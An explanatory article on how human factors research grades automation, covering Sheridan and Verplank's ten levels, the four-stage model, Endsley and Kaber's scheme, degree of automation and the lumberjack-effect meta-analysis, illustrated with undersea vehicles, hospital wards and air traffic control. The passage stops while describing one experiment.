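# Stages, levels and degree of automation: how human factors research grades automation, and whether the grading holds up

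## Background: the ten-level scale of 1978

Levels of automation are grades for how much of a function a machine does, from none of it to all of it. They are used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. The best-known set has ten grades, which Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Other researchers later sorted automation by stage, meaning the part of a person's thinking or acting that the machine takes over. Some of them combine stage and level into one ordering, the degree of automation, and predict from it that more automation helps while everything works and hurts when the automation fails. Researchers disagree about whether any of these schemes can support such a prediction. Part of the difficulty comes from what the 1978 scale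 contained and how later authors shortened it.

### The basic terms

Suppose a research ship has lost an instrument package on the seabed. An operator on board sends down an unmanned vehicle with a sonar, a camera and a mechanical arm. The sonar detects five objects that might be the package. A person or a machine has to choose an object, drive the vehicle to it, inspect it, and pick it up if it is the package.

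Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person did or could do, such as a computer steering the vehicle to one of the objects. Function allocation is the design decision about which functions go to people and which to machines. The designers might give the steering to the computer and let the operator choose the object. Workload is how much of the operator's limited attention and thought the job requires. Steering by hand against a current, with a poor picture, requires a lot. Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of the current situation and anticipation of what comes next. An operator with good situation awareness knows where the vehicle is, understands that its battery is running down, and foresees that it will have to surface before it reaches the fifth object.

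Automation can fail by stopping or by continuing to run and doing the wrong thing. The steering computer may shut down, or it may take the vehicle to a rock that its software has misidentified as the package. Either way, the operator has to notice and step in. For this reason, researchers distinguish routine performance (how well the person and the machine do together while the automation works) from return-to-manual performance (how well the person does the task after the automation has broken down). An operator who has not steered by hand for a month may recover packages quickly while the computer works but steer badly when it stops.

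"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the classic aim of automation as replacing human manual control, planning and problem solving with automatic devices and computers. It also cites the observation that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. Designers usually leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator of a well-automated vehicle therefore has little to do until something goes wrong, and then must do the hardest part of the job.

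### Fitts's list of what people and machines do better

Human factors grew out of the Second World War. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, recalled cockpits and gun-aiming systems with displays that operators could not read and controls that small operators could not reach. Governments assigned psychologists and physiologists to work on these faults, many of whom set up laboratories in universities and companies after the war.

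*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) laid out a long-range research programme for American air traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote the report, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. They wanted engineers to consult psychologists on questions including which jobs in the system people should do and which machines should do. They answered that question themselves with a list of what each does better, which later writers nicknamed the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

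Sheridan reprinted the list in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. According to the list, people are better at noticing very faint lights, sounds or chemical traces, recognising patterns in what they see or hear, improvising, storing information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and using judgment. Machines are better at reacting fast when a control signal arrives, exerting a large force in a steady and exact way, holding information for a moment before wiping all of it, and deductive reasoning. A designer who follows the list assigns each function of a system to whichever is better at it. In the search for the lost package, the operator would recognise a half-buried instrument in a murky picture, and the computer would hold the vehicle at a constant depth.

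The list is out of date. As Sheridan noted in the same book, modern sensors and computers outperform people in several of the categories, and several international meetings have failed to agree on a replacement, perhaps because the machines keep improving. Another weakness is the shortage of performance data for comparing people with machines. Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of levels of automation, pointed out that Fitts's group saw the need for a research programme to produce such data. Nearly 35 years later, they added, the reviewer Price still found a "general weakness of applicability" in methods of function allocation, which assumed large quantities of human performance data that a designer could calibrate to the conditions of a new system.

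Fitts and colleagues also questioned whether human operators are suited to most monitoring tasks, a doubt that persisted in later work on automation. In the foreword to their report, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind it, expected some readers to dispute the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines, and he hoped that experiments would settle the matter. If this view is right, a designer who automates a function and asks a person to watch the automation has moved that person from a job people may do well to one they do badly.

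The method is also limited because it assigns each function entirely to either a person or a machine and has no category for a function they perform together.

### Why undersea vehicles fell between manual and automatic

Sheridan and Verplank worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on teleoperators, machines with sensors and arms or propellers that a person controls from a distance. Undersea work in the 1970s needed them because divers were reaching their limits of depth and skill, and going further put lives at risk. Some undersea tasks are the same every time and suit fixed automation, but many vary, and no robot could do those unaided.

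Manual control from the surface was also difficult, especially for vehicles without a cable to the ship. Messages to such a vehicle usually travel through the water as sound, at about 1,500 metres a second. A vehicle three kilometres away therefore receives a command two seconds after the operator gives it, and the operator sees the result at least two seconds after that. Sound also carries far less information than a cable, so the picture arrives as a series of stills. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" display over the slow-scan video or sonar picture. In his simulations, operators with this aid kept good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible. He described automatic control as no better developed, since such vehicles had so far only followed simple pre-programmed paths or homed in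 on a target, and precise navigation around obstacles would take more than that.

So a designer who had to give steering entirely to the operator or entirely to the computer would have had a bad vehicle either way. The engineers at MIT instead pursued supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined it as a situation in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then tries to reach them automatically. The person plans, teaches the machine by giving it commands, monitors it as it carries them out, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from experience. Sheridan compared this to the relation between a supervisor and a human subordinate in an organisation.

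Supervisory control often uses two computers. One is near the operator, takes commands in a form convenient to people and helps with planning. The other is with the machine at the work site and runs the motors from its own sensor readings. Only occasional commands and reports have to cross the water between them, because the computer at the work site makes the fast corrections there without delay.

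Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, described a working example, a remote manipulator called SUPERMAN. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine did the well-defined subtasks. In a program for taking a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator guides the gripper onto the nut and presses a button to record the position. The machine grasps the nut, makes half a turn, and pulls. If it meets more than a set amount of force, the nut is still on the thread, so the machine lets go, returns to the recorded position and turns again. Otherwise, the nut is free. The operator can take over at any point by moving the control stick or pressing a stop button.

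A human and a machine share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over completely and may later take it back. A two-column list of their strengths can't represent either arrangement.

Sheridan also described the development of such machines in six steps. First, the operator works on the task directly, by hand. Second, displays and controls come between the operator and the task. Third, a computer improves the displays and carries out commands without checking the result. Fourth, the computer answers the operator's questions and uses its own sensors to correct its actions. Fifth, the machinery splits into the two computers, with distance between them. Sixth, one person supervises several remote machines at once. These steps describe how the equipment is arranged. Even at the last step, a designer still has to settle how much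 of each decision in the job the operator makes.

### The ten levels

The 1978 scale grades that division of decisions. It is a single table in a 188-page report, in which Sheridan and Verplank also reviewed undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages for manipulators and what researchers then knew about operators' performance. The scale applies to one decision at a time, such as which of the five sonar objects to inspect next in the search for the lost package. The person or the machine has to find the options, select one and start the action, and the machine may or may not tell the person what it has done.

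1. The operator does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. The operator studies the sonar record, settles on object C and enters its position, and the computer drives the vehicle there.
2. The computer helps by working out the options. It lists the five objects; the operator picks one and starts the run.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the operator need not follow. It lists all five and recommends C, but the operator can send the vehicle to A.
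4. The computer selects an action, and the operator may or may not do it. It settles on C, and nothing moves until the operator starts the run.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the operator approves. The operator presses "yes" and the computer starts the run to C.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the operator in plenty of time to stop it. It announces that the vehicle will leave for C in ten minutes, and the vehicle leaves unless the operator objects.
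7. The computer does the whole job and necessarily tells the operator what it did. The operator learns that the vehicle has been to C.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the operator what it did only if the operator asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the operator what it did only if it, the computer, decides that the operator should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and tells the operator only if it decides that the operator should know. It may conclude that none of the five objects deserves a visit and leave the operator unaware that the question came up.

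The levels differ from one another in more than one way. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes on more of the work of finding and choosing options. At level 5 it also starts the action once the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer does the same work, but what the operator hears about it afterwards differs, which is one reason researchers argue over whether the ten levels form a true order.

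The scale grades a single decision, so a vehicle as a whole need not have one level. The same vehicle might choose objects at level 3, hold its depth at level 8 and close its gripper at level 5. "A level 5 vehicle" is shorthand at best, and it can mislead anyone who does not know which decision the speaker means.

Sheridan wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed the scale to counter a popular notion of the time, that a system was either automated or not. When critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, he replied that the original paper had never intended to give any. Sheridan was describing his own motives decades later, but the 1978 abstract is consistent with his account. Sheridan and Verplank presented the report as a review of the factors that matter in remote control, with a closing section on research needs. They used the phrase "degree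 of automation" loosely in the report, for one of the things on which an operator's control depends. The technical sense, which combines stage with level, came later.

### The short version of 2000

Many readers know the scale from a later, condensed list of ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The list was part of a model with four stages of automation. The scale began as a description, but Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent.

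The 1978 table describes each level and lists the human's and the computer's functions in separate columns. The entries are short actions, such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it, and arrows between the columns show what each passes to the other. The 2000 list has one line per level, describing what the computer does. The content of some levels also changed.

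| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person makes all decisions and takes all actions |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | The computer suggests one option |
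| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the person a restricted time to veto before it acts |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

The change of subject explains the change at level 1. An operator on a ship cannot touch the seabed, so even the lowest level in the undersea report includes a machine that carries out the order, and that machine can be elaborate. The program that unscrews a nut and checks the force at each pull would count as level 1 if the operator had decided on the action and handed it over. In the 2000 version, level 1 is manual work, which suits a general model better but excludes such machines from that level.

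Levels 3 and 4 differ between the original scale and the short list. A computer that lists five sonar objects and recommends one is at level 3 on the original scale but at level 4 on the short list, where level 3 means that the computer narrows the options. A reader comparing "level 3" systems from two studies therefore has to find out which version each study used.

The short version loses the most at level 6. In the original table, the operator at this level judges the computer's choice and approves or stops it. The arrows show that the computer selects an action, notifies the operator and gives the operator a chance to answer before it starts. A designer who reads across the row can see that someone has to be free to receive the notice and has to know enough about the situation to tell a good choice from a bad one. In human factors terms, these are demands on workload and situation awareness.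 The short version describes a computer that allows a veto but leaves out what the operator must do to use it.

The time allowed for a veto also changed. "Plenty of time" is vague, but a design can still fail to provide it. Suppose the computer gives five seconds' notice before the vehicle leaves for object C, while the operator is busy freeing the arm of a second vehicle from a net. This arrangement fits level 6 of the 2000 list, which gives the operator a restricted time to veto, but not level 6 of the 1978 list, because the operator has no real chance to stop the run. In practice the operator is closer to level 7, and finds out where the vehicle has gone after it has left.

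## The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

The ten-level scale grades how a person and a computer divide a decision, but machines also help before anyone has a decision to make. Radar finds an aircraft that an air traffic controller cannot see, and software can predict where it will be in five minutes. Neither chooses anything, so neither fits well on the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that automation is more than a single quantity. Under their 2000 model, a designer asks which stage of a person's thinking or acting is automated, and then how much.

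They had a practical reason for separating these questions. Engineers often automate whatever the technology allows or whatever saves money, and leave the rest to the operator. This can do harm because automation, according to Parasuraman and colleagues, also changes the work that remains and can give people new coordination to do. For example, an automatic infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. A nurse who uses one no longer counts drops in a tube, but has to program the pump, check the program and answer the alarms. A machine that diagnosed the patient would change the nurse's work differently, even if an engineer thought it just as advanced as the pump.

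### The four stages

The model starts from a simple account of how a person handles a situation. The person takes in information, makes sense of it, decides what to do, and does it. A machine can perform a counterpart of each step, and these counterparts are the four stages of automation.

Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. In a person, it includes pointing the eyes and ears at something, picking up what is there, and attending to only some of it. At a low level of automation, a machine only moves its sensors, as a radar does when it sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At a moderate level, it also organises what it has picked up, for example by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting one that may be in trouble. At a high level, it filters the data and shows the operator only some of it. The step from highlighting to filtering is important because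 filtering can hide an aircraft the controller needs to see, whereas highlighting the wrong aircraft still leaves the others visible.

In information analysis, the machine takes over work that a person does through inference and working memory, the small mental store for what someone is currently thinking about. At a low level, the machine projects a reading into the future. The predictor display that Verplank proposed for undersea vehicles, for example, showed operators where the vehicle was heading and left the steering to them. At a higher level, the machine combines several variables into one value or picture. Controllers who bring aircraft in to two converging runways, for instance, have to imagine one aircraft's position on the other's approach path, but a display can draw it for them.

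Decision and action selection is the choice among alternatives, and the ten levels apply directly to this stage. Parasuraman and colleagues gave two cockpit examples. A ground proximity warning system tells a pilot who is flying too close to the ground to pull up. The pilot can ignore the warning, so the system is at level 4, where the computer suggests one option. A system for combat aircraft that takes control if the pilot does not react is at level 7.

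A machine at the decision-selection stage needs a measure of how good or bad the possible outcomes are, which a machine at the analysis stage can do without. Software's diagnosis of an infection is either right or wrong, although nobody may know which until later, but software that recommends an operation has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary operation against the harm of an untreated disease. A surgeon who fully accepts the diagnosis may still reject the recommendation because the surgeon or the patient weighs those harms differently.

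The last stage, action implementation, is carrying out the choice, which a person would do by hand or by voice. Its level of automation depends on how much of the physical work the machine does. With a basic photocopier, the user sorts and staples the pages, while a more automated one does both. An air traffic controller who has decided to hand an aircraft to a colleague may be able to do it with one key press, where an older system would require several steps and a spoken message.

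The ten numbered levels belong to the decision stage, and the 2000 paper titles its condensed list "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". A designer cannot apply the list unchanged to the other stages, because it describes things like suggesting an action or waiting for a veto, which a radar does not do. For those stages, Parasuraman and colleagues described a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic and illustrated it with examples like the ones above. "High" therefore means near the top of the range for that stage, and the model gives no way to compare a high level of filtering with a high level of stapling.

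### Two profiles for one hospital system

A system can have a different level at each stage, and the list of its four levels is its automation profile. Suppose that a patient's blood pressure begins to fall a few hours after an operation. Somebody or something has to notice the fall, find the cause, choose a treatment and deliver it. A hospital could buy a monitor that raises an alert, software that makes a diagnosis, software that recommends a treatment, and an infusion pump. It could also buy some of these and leave the rest to the staff. Here are two possible systems:

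| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: the monitor hides normal readings and alerts the nurse to abnormal ones | Low: sensors record every reading, and the nurse watches the screen |
| Information analysis | High: software combines the readings and names the most probable cause | Manual: the doctor makes the diagnosis and types it in |
| Decision and action selection | Manual: the doctor chooses the treatment | Fairly high: software chooses a drug and a dose, and the doctor has one minute to veto them |
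| Action implementation | Low: the nurse sets the rate, and the pump keeps to it | High: the pump starts by itself and adjusts the rate as the pressure changes |

Both systems could fairly be called highly automated, but they would change the ward's work in opposite ways. System A gives the doctor a diagnosis, and the doctor has to decide what to do about it. With system B, the doctor makes the diagnosis and then supervises a machine that acts on it.

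The systems also fail differently. Suppose the software in system A diagnoses internal bleeding when the patient has an infection. The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and may then notice that the patient has a fever, which does not fit the diagnosis. This check is limited because the monitor hides normal readings, which can also be evidence against a diagnosis. In system B, the doctor may correctly diagnose the infection, but the software may then choose a drug that is dangerous for this patient's heart. If another patient needs the doctor during that minute, the pump starts delivering the drug.

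The stages are not completely independent. A machine that carries out its own decisions without the operator's approval must also have a high level of action implementation. Many real systems would also base the machine's recommendation on its own diagnosis, so an early mistake would affect every later stage. Still, a designer has many combinations to choose from, and the levels don't have to stay fixed while the system is running. Under adaptive automation, which Parasuraman and colleagues also discussed, the machine takes over more tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the workload falls.

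### The design procedure

The model comes with a procedure for choosing a profile. The designer first decides which stages to automate. On the ward, for example, the nurses may miss drops in blood pressure at night, which is a problem of acquisition. If they notice every drop but the doctors take too long to find the cause, the problem is analysis, and a better alarm would not help.

Next, the designer picks a provisional level for each chosen stage and considers how that level would affect the people who work with the machine. This is the model's main test, and it has four primary criteria.

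The first is mental workload. Automation can reduce it, as when a display shows a position that a controller would otherwise have to imagine. But automation can also increase workload if the machine is awkward to start or requires a lot of typing. A doctor who has to enter twenty test results before the software will recommend a drug may find it quicker to choose one without help.

Situation awareness is the second criterion. People notice changes less well when someone or something else makes them. If the pump in system B adjusts its own rate all night, the nurse may not realise that the patient has needed more and more of the drug to keep the same blood pressure.

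The third criterion, complacency, is the operator's failure to check the machine enough. It is most likely when the machine is very reliable but not perfect and the operator has other things to do. A nurse with eight patients has little reason to look at the readings from a monitor that has never missed a fall, and not looking does no harm until the monitor misses one.

The fourth is skill degradation, in which people gradually get worse at a task they have stopped doing. A doctor who has accepted the software's doses for two years may be slow to calculate one when the software is down. Losses of awareness, checking and skill can all affect an operator at once, because the operator needs all three when the machine fails.

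Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated this test with an invented example. Suppose research on some system has found that people and machine together do better at level 4 than with no automation, and that they do worse above level 6. The designer can then rule out the levels above 6 and apply a second test to the rest.

The second test uses secondary criteria, mainly automation reliability and the consequences of decisions and actions. Reliability matters because the benefits in the first test depend on the machine usually working. An alarm that goes off for no reason ten times a night adds to nurses' workload, and after a week they may ignore it. Designers can estimate reliability in advance, but some software faults appear only in circumstances that nobody tested. A machine may also do exactly what its designers intended, but in a situation they did not anticipate.

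The risk of an error depends on how likely it is and how much harm it does. If a machine that sorts photocopies and one that chooses heart drugs each make one mistake in a thousand, the same failure rate justifies very different levels of automation. A high level is reasonable where mistakes do little harm. It can also be reasonable where the harm would be severe but a person would be too slow to prevent it. The example in the 2000 paper is a nuclear reactor that automatically lowers its control rods when it detects certain serious faults, because the operators could not reliably react in time.

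Other secondary criteria include the price of the system and who is liable for accidents. In *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman (2000) added the ease of fitting the automation into the rest of the system. If a level fails on any of these criteria, the designer picks another and repeats the tests. The result may be a range of acceptable levels rather than one.

Unlike Fitts's list, this procedure does not go out of date as machines improve, because the designer asks how the arrangement will affect the person. But it also needs performance data. In the invented example, somebody had already measured performance at level 4 and above level 6. The designer of a new hospital system will rarely have such measurements, and will have to borrow from studies of other tasks or run new ones. Without that evidence, the claim that level 6 would make the staff complacent is only the designer's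 opinion.

### Recommendations for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the procedure to future systems for air traffic control. Wickens and Parasuraman had worked on a United States National Research Council study of the field, published in 1998, which already sorted automation by stage. A controller is responsible for the aircraft in one block of airspace and has to keep them a safe distance apart while getting them where they are going. As traffic increases, the controller has more to watch, predict and decide.

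Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended high levels of automation for information acquisition and information analysis, provided the automation is reliable. An example would be software that detects when two aircraft are on course to pass too close and shows the controller where and when. It saves the controller a good deal of mental work and leaves open the choice of what to do about the aircraft.

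For decisions, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended a level of automation that depends on risk. They accepted a high level where a mistake would do little harm. In risky situations they set the upper limit at level 4 on their list, where the computer suggests a preferred action but does not carry it out. The software could propose that one of the two aircraft climb, but the controller would have to accept the proposal and give the instruction. The researchers worried mainly that a controller would stop following the traffic closely because the computer usually resolves such conflicts, and would then have to resolve a difficult one alone.

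For designers who go beyond that limit anyway, Parasuraman and colleagues advised keeping action implementation at a moderate level, so that a person still has to act before the decision takes effect. Even pressing a key to send the instruction gives the controller a last chance to notice a mistake.

This advice is sensible, but the ten levels don't express it well. From level 5 upwards, they describe who starts the action as well as who makes the choice. A system in which the computer decides and the controller must press a key is therefore at level 5 for decisions, however little the controller had to do with the choice. Describing "high decision automation with moderate action automation" requires a decision scale that grades only who makes the choice.

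### What the model leaves open

Parasuraman and colleagues described their four stages as a gross simplification of human thinking. In most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and people often cycle between perceiving and acting instead of moving from the first stage to the last. For example, a doctor who is unsure why the patient's blood pressure is falling may give some fluid at once, both as a treatment and to see whether the response points to the cause. A pump that gave a small test dose and measured the response would also be acting and acquiring information at the same time, so a designer would have to decide whether to count it under the first stage or the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues defended the simplification as a useful starting point for design, which doesn't require the stages to be separate events in the brain.

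Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also denied that the model prescribes what to automate. Two competent teams could follow every step and arrive at different automation profiles for the same ward, because they had different evidence about complacency or disagreed about how serious a wrong dose would be. Their description of the model as an "objective basis" seems a little strong for a procedure that requires so much judgement, although it does oblige designers to state their reasons at each stage, so that others can challenge them. Parasuraman himself classed the approach as qualitative. He reviewed several mathematical and computer models of how people work with automation, and said that combining such models with the qualitative approach was an important task for future research.

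The model also has no rule for ranking whole profiles. System A has more automation than system B at the first two stages and less at the last two, and the procedure does not require the hospital to decide which is more automated overall. Later researchers wanted to make such comparisons, so they combined stage and level into a single degree of automation.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

A year before the four-stage model appeared, Endsley and Kaber (1999) published another way of dividing a task into parts, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Like Sheridan and Verplank, they objected to treating automation as a choice between a person and a machine. They were interested in the levels in between, because an operator still involved in the task may keep better situation awareness and cope better when the automation fails. They wanted the scheme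 to apply to many kinds of mental and physical work, including flying, air traffic control and the remote control of machines.

Their scheme has four functions. Monitoring means taking in the information that shows the state of the system, for example from displays. Generating means thinking of options, selecting means deciding on one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. Each function goes to the human, to the computer or to both, and each of the ten levels is one combination:

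| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
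| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At level 3, a doctor would think of the possible treatments and choose one, and a computer would deliver it. At level 5, the computer would also propose treatments, but the doctor could add others before choosing. At level 7, the doctor could choose only from the computer's list, which is why the level is called "rigid system". At level 9, the computer would do everything while the doctor watched and stepped in if necessary, and at level 10 the doctor could not step in.

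Four functions with three ways to assign each give 81 possible combinations. Endsley and Kaber's table contains the ten they thought worth distinguishing. A profile in the four-stage model can take any combination the machinery allows, with finer differences within each stage. The ten levels are easier to use in an experiment, however, because a researcher can build levels 5 and 6 of the same simulated task and know exactly which function was reassigned, as Endsley and Kaber did when they tested their scheme on thirty people.

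The two schemes also divide the task at different points. Endsley and Kaber separate generating options from selecting one, while the four-stage model combines them. Designers of advisory software need this distinction, for example when a computer lists treatments and a doctor picks one. But Endsley and Kaber have no separate function for information analysis. In system A on the hospital ward, the computer and the nurse share the monitoring, the doctor generates and selects the treatments, and the nurse and the pump share the implementing, so it is a level 2 system, "action support". The diagnostic software is the most sophisticated part of system A, but the system would still be at level 2 if the hospital removed that software and kept the alarm.

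Kaber and Endsley also tried the scheme on the cockpit of the MD-11, a three-engined airliner. For *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, Mississippi State University's report to NASA on work in 1999, the team studied the pilots' manuals, visited an airline's training centre and consulted experienced MD-11 pilots. To classify the automatic flight modes, they first sorted the flight control functions into monitoring, planning, decision making and control action. They then worked out whether the pilot or the computer handled each function in each mode, and looked for the level in the scheme that divided the functions the same way.

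Most of the modes were at low levels, and often they only helped pilots carry out flight control actions. In a later report on the project, Kaber (2000) compared the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude modes to level 3, batch processing. The pilot chooses and enters a heading, and the autopilot turns the aircraft and holds it there. To represent the higher levels, the team had to imagine an expert system, which the MD-11 did not have, that would generate flight plans, judge their safety and efficiency, and choose the best one. In this classification, the pilots still did most of the planning and deciding, even though the aircraft could follow a route without anyone touching the controls.

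## Combining stage and level into one degree of automation

The four-stage model has no rule for ranking whole profiles, but testing the claim that more automation makes failures worse requires one. Several researchers adopted a rule called the degree of automation (DOA). Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) write in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that Wickens and four colleagues introduced it in 2010. The degree rises when a machine does more of the work within a stage or takes on a later stage.

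Control room alarms can show both kinds of increase. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the fault has a higher degree of automation, although both belong to the information analysis stage. A system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still, because it helps with the decision.

### Three postulates and four comparisons

The main test of this ordering is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, from 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, later described it as their test of whether a higher degree of automation helps in routine work and hurts when the automation fails. The team, which included Manzey, began with three postulates. They hold when everything else about the two systems is equal:

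1. A higher level of automation is more automation.
2. A later stage of automation is more automation.
3. A combination of higher levels and a greater number of automated stages is more automation.

These postulates are agreements about how to use the word "more". Experiments can show whether ranking systems this way helps predict how people perform with them, but not that choosing a drug is more automation than naming a disease. The team offered the ranking to readers who accept the postulates, and added that researchers in the field usually make the same assumptions when they call one system more automated than another.

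The team illustrated the postulates with four comparisons. In the versions below, each profile gives the level of automation for acquisition, analysis, selection and implementation, in that order, with 0 for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high.

| Case | System A | System B | Which has more automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure levels | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | B, which has a higher level at the same stage |
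| Pure stages | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | B, which has the same level at a later stage |
| Aggregation | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | B, which has a higher level at a later stage |
| Confound | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | The postulates give no answer |

On a hospital ward, software that names the one most probable cause of a fall in blood pressure has a higher level of automation than software that lists five possible causes. This is the pure-levels case, because both programs work at the diagnosis stage. In the confounded case, the hospital compares the software that names one cause with software that makes no diagnosis but lists treatments for the doctor to choose from. The diagnostic software has the higher level, but the treatment software works at a later stage.

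Adding up the numbers gives A 2 and B 1, but this doesn't settle the confound, because the numbers are only labels for "manual", "low" and "high", and the sum assumes that a step at one stage is worth as much as a step at any other. If a step in selection counts one and a half times as much as a step in analysis, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, so A still has more automation. If it counts three times as much, B scores 3 and has more automation than A. The postulates don't fix these weights. The team concluded that such a comparison would need an interval or ratio scale, on which the distances between values mean something, and they had no confidence that anyone had built one or could. They added that none of the experiments in their meta-analysis involved such a comparison.

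The same difficulty arises with the two hospital systems from the previous section. System B has more automation than system A at the last two stages but less at the first two, and the postulates include no rule for weighing the increase against the decrease. Degree of automation is therefore at best a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of systems.

Even the pure-stages case is more open to dispute than it seems. System B in that row does not do what system A does, so ranking it higher means accepting that helping with a decision counts for more than helping with a diagnosis. In the published experiments, though, systems with automation at a later stage usually had it at the earlier stages too. Ranking (0, 1, 1, 0) above (0, 1, 0, 0) is much easier to accept, because the first system does everything the second does and more.

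### The lumberjack effect

The prediction that goes with this ordering, called the lumberjack effect, is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from a saying that Wickens and colleagues give as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Their example is a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings inside a patient's body. With a more automated version, surgeons should work faster and more accurately when the system is right, and do worse when it is wrong. According to NASA training slides, the harm is greatest at the first failure. Surgeons who have never seen the system make a mistake have had no chance to learn to recognize one.

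The proposed explanation is that when a machine does more of the thinking or physical work, the person does less, unless the machine creates new tasks. The person can then attend to other jobs, and usually does, since getting more done is often the reason for buying the machine. With less attention on the automated task, the person gradually loses track of the situation, or of what the machine is doing, and is badly placed to take over when it fails. On this account, workload and situation awareness fall for the same reason, so a designer cannot easily reduce workload without reducing awareness too.

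How much this matters to a designer depends on the shape of the trade-off. If performance after a failure stays the same from the lowest degree of automation almost to the highest, and then drops sharply, the designer can stop just before the drop and get nearly all the benefit without making failures worse. If every small increase in automation makes failures a little worse, the designer has to weigh the gain in ordinary work against the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability. An automatic system that saves a nurse 20 seconds per patient, but adds 10 minutes once in every thousand patients, still saves almost 20 seconds per patient on average. But the system is no longer worthwhile if a patient dies because of those 10 minutes. The designer therefore needs to know the sizes of the effects as well as their direction.

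### How the meta-analysis worked

Individual experiments had given mixed results. After a failure, operators with a higher degree of automation did worse in some experiments but not in others, and in still others they did best with a medium degree. The team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards for experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. Jamieson and Skraaning reject the team's conclusions from these experiments but called the selection criteria reasonable.

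The experiments came from fields as different as aviation and process control, and they used very different measures, such as the seconds a person took to find a fault or the percentage of correct decisions. The team therefore converted everything to ranks. Within each experiment, one researcher ranked the conditions by degree of automation and two others checked the ranking. Manual work always received rank 0, the lowest degree of automation rank 1, and so on.

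They then ranked the same conditions by outcome. If two conditions differed significantly (p < .05), the better one received the higher rank; otherwise the two tied. A standard meta-analysis would have used effect sizes, which measure how large each difference is, but few of the original papers reported them.

The team also had to decide which measures to group together. Return-to-manual performance covered only complete breakdowns. If the automation kept running and operators followed its wrong advice, or missed a problem because the automation had not reported it, the team counted this as evidence of poor situation awareness, along with the results of tests that ask people directly what is going on. The situation awareness results therefore partly describe how people cope with failures, as well as what they know beforehand.

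Finally, the team calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares two rankings pair by pair, for each experiment and outcome. A value of +1 means that the outcome rises at every step up in automation, −1 means that it falls at every step, and 0 means that there is no consistent direction. The team then averaged these values across experiments, giving each experiment equal weight regardless of how many people took part.

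### One experiment by hand

In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's first experiment, one of the 18, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen or pressure steady by hand for the minute that the repair took. One group worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The diagnosis aid named the fault, the advice aid also listed the actions needed, and the action aid also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. The students with aids used them only in the second, third and fourth of five blocks, and worked by hand in the first and last.

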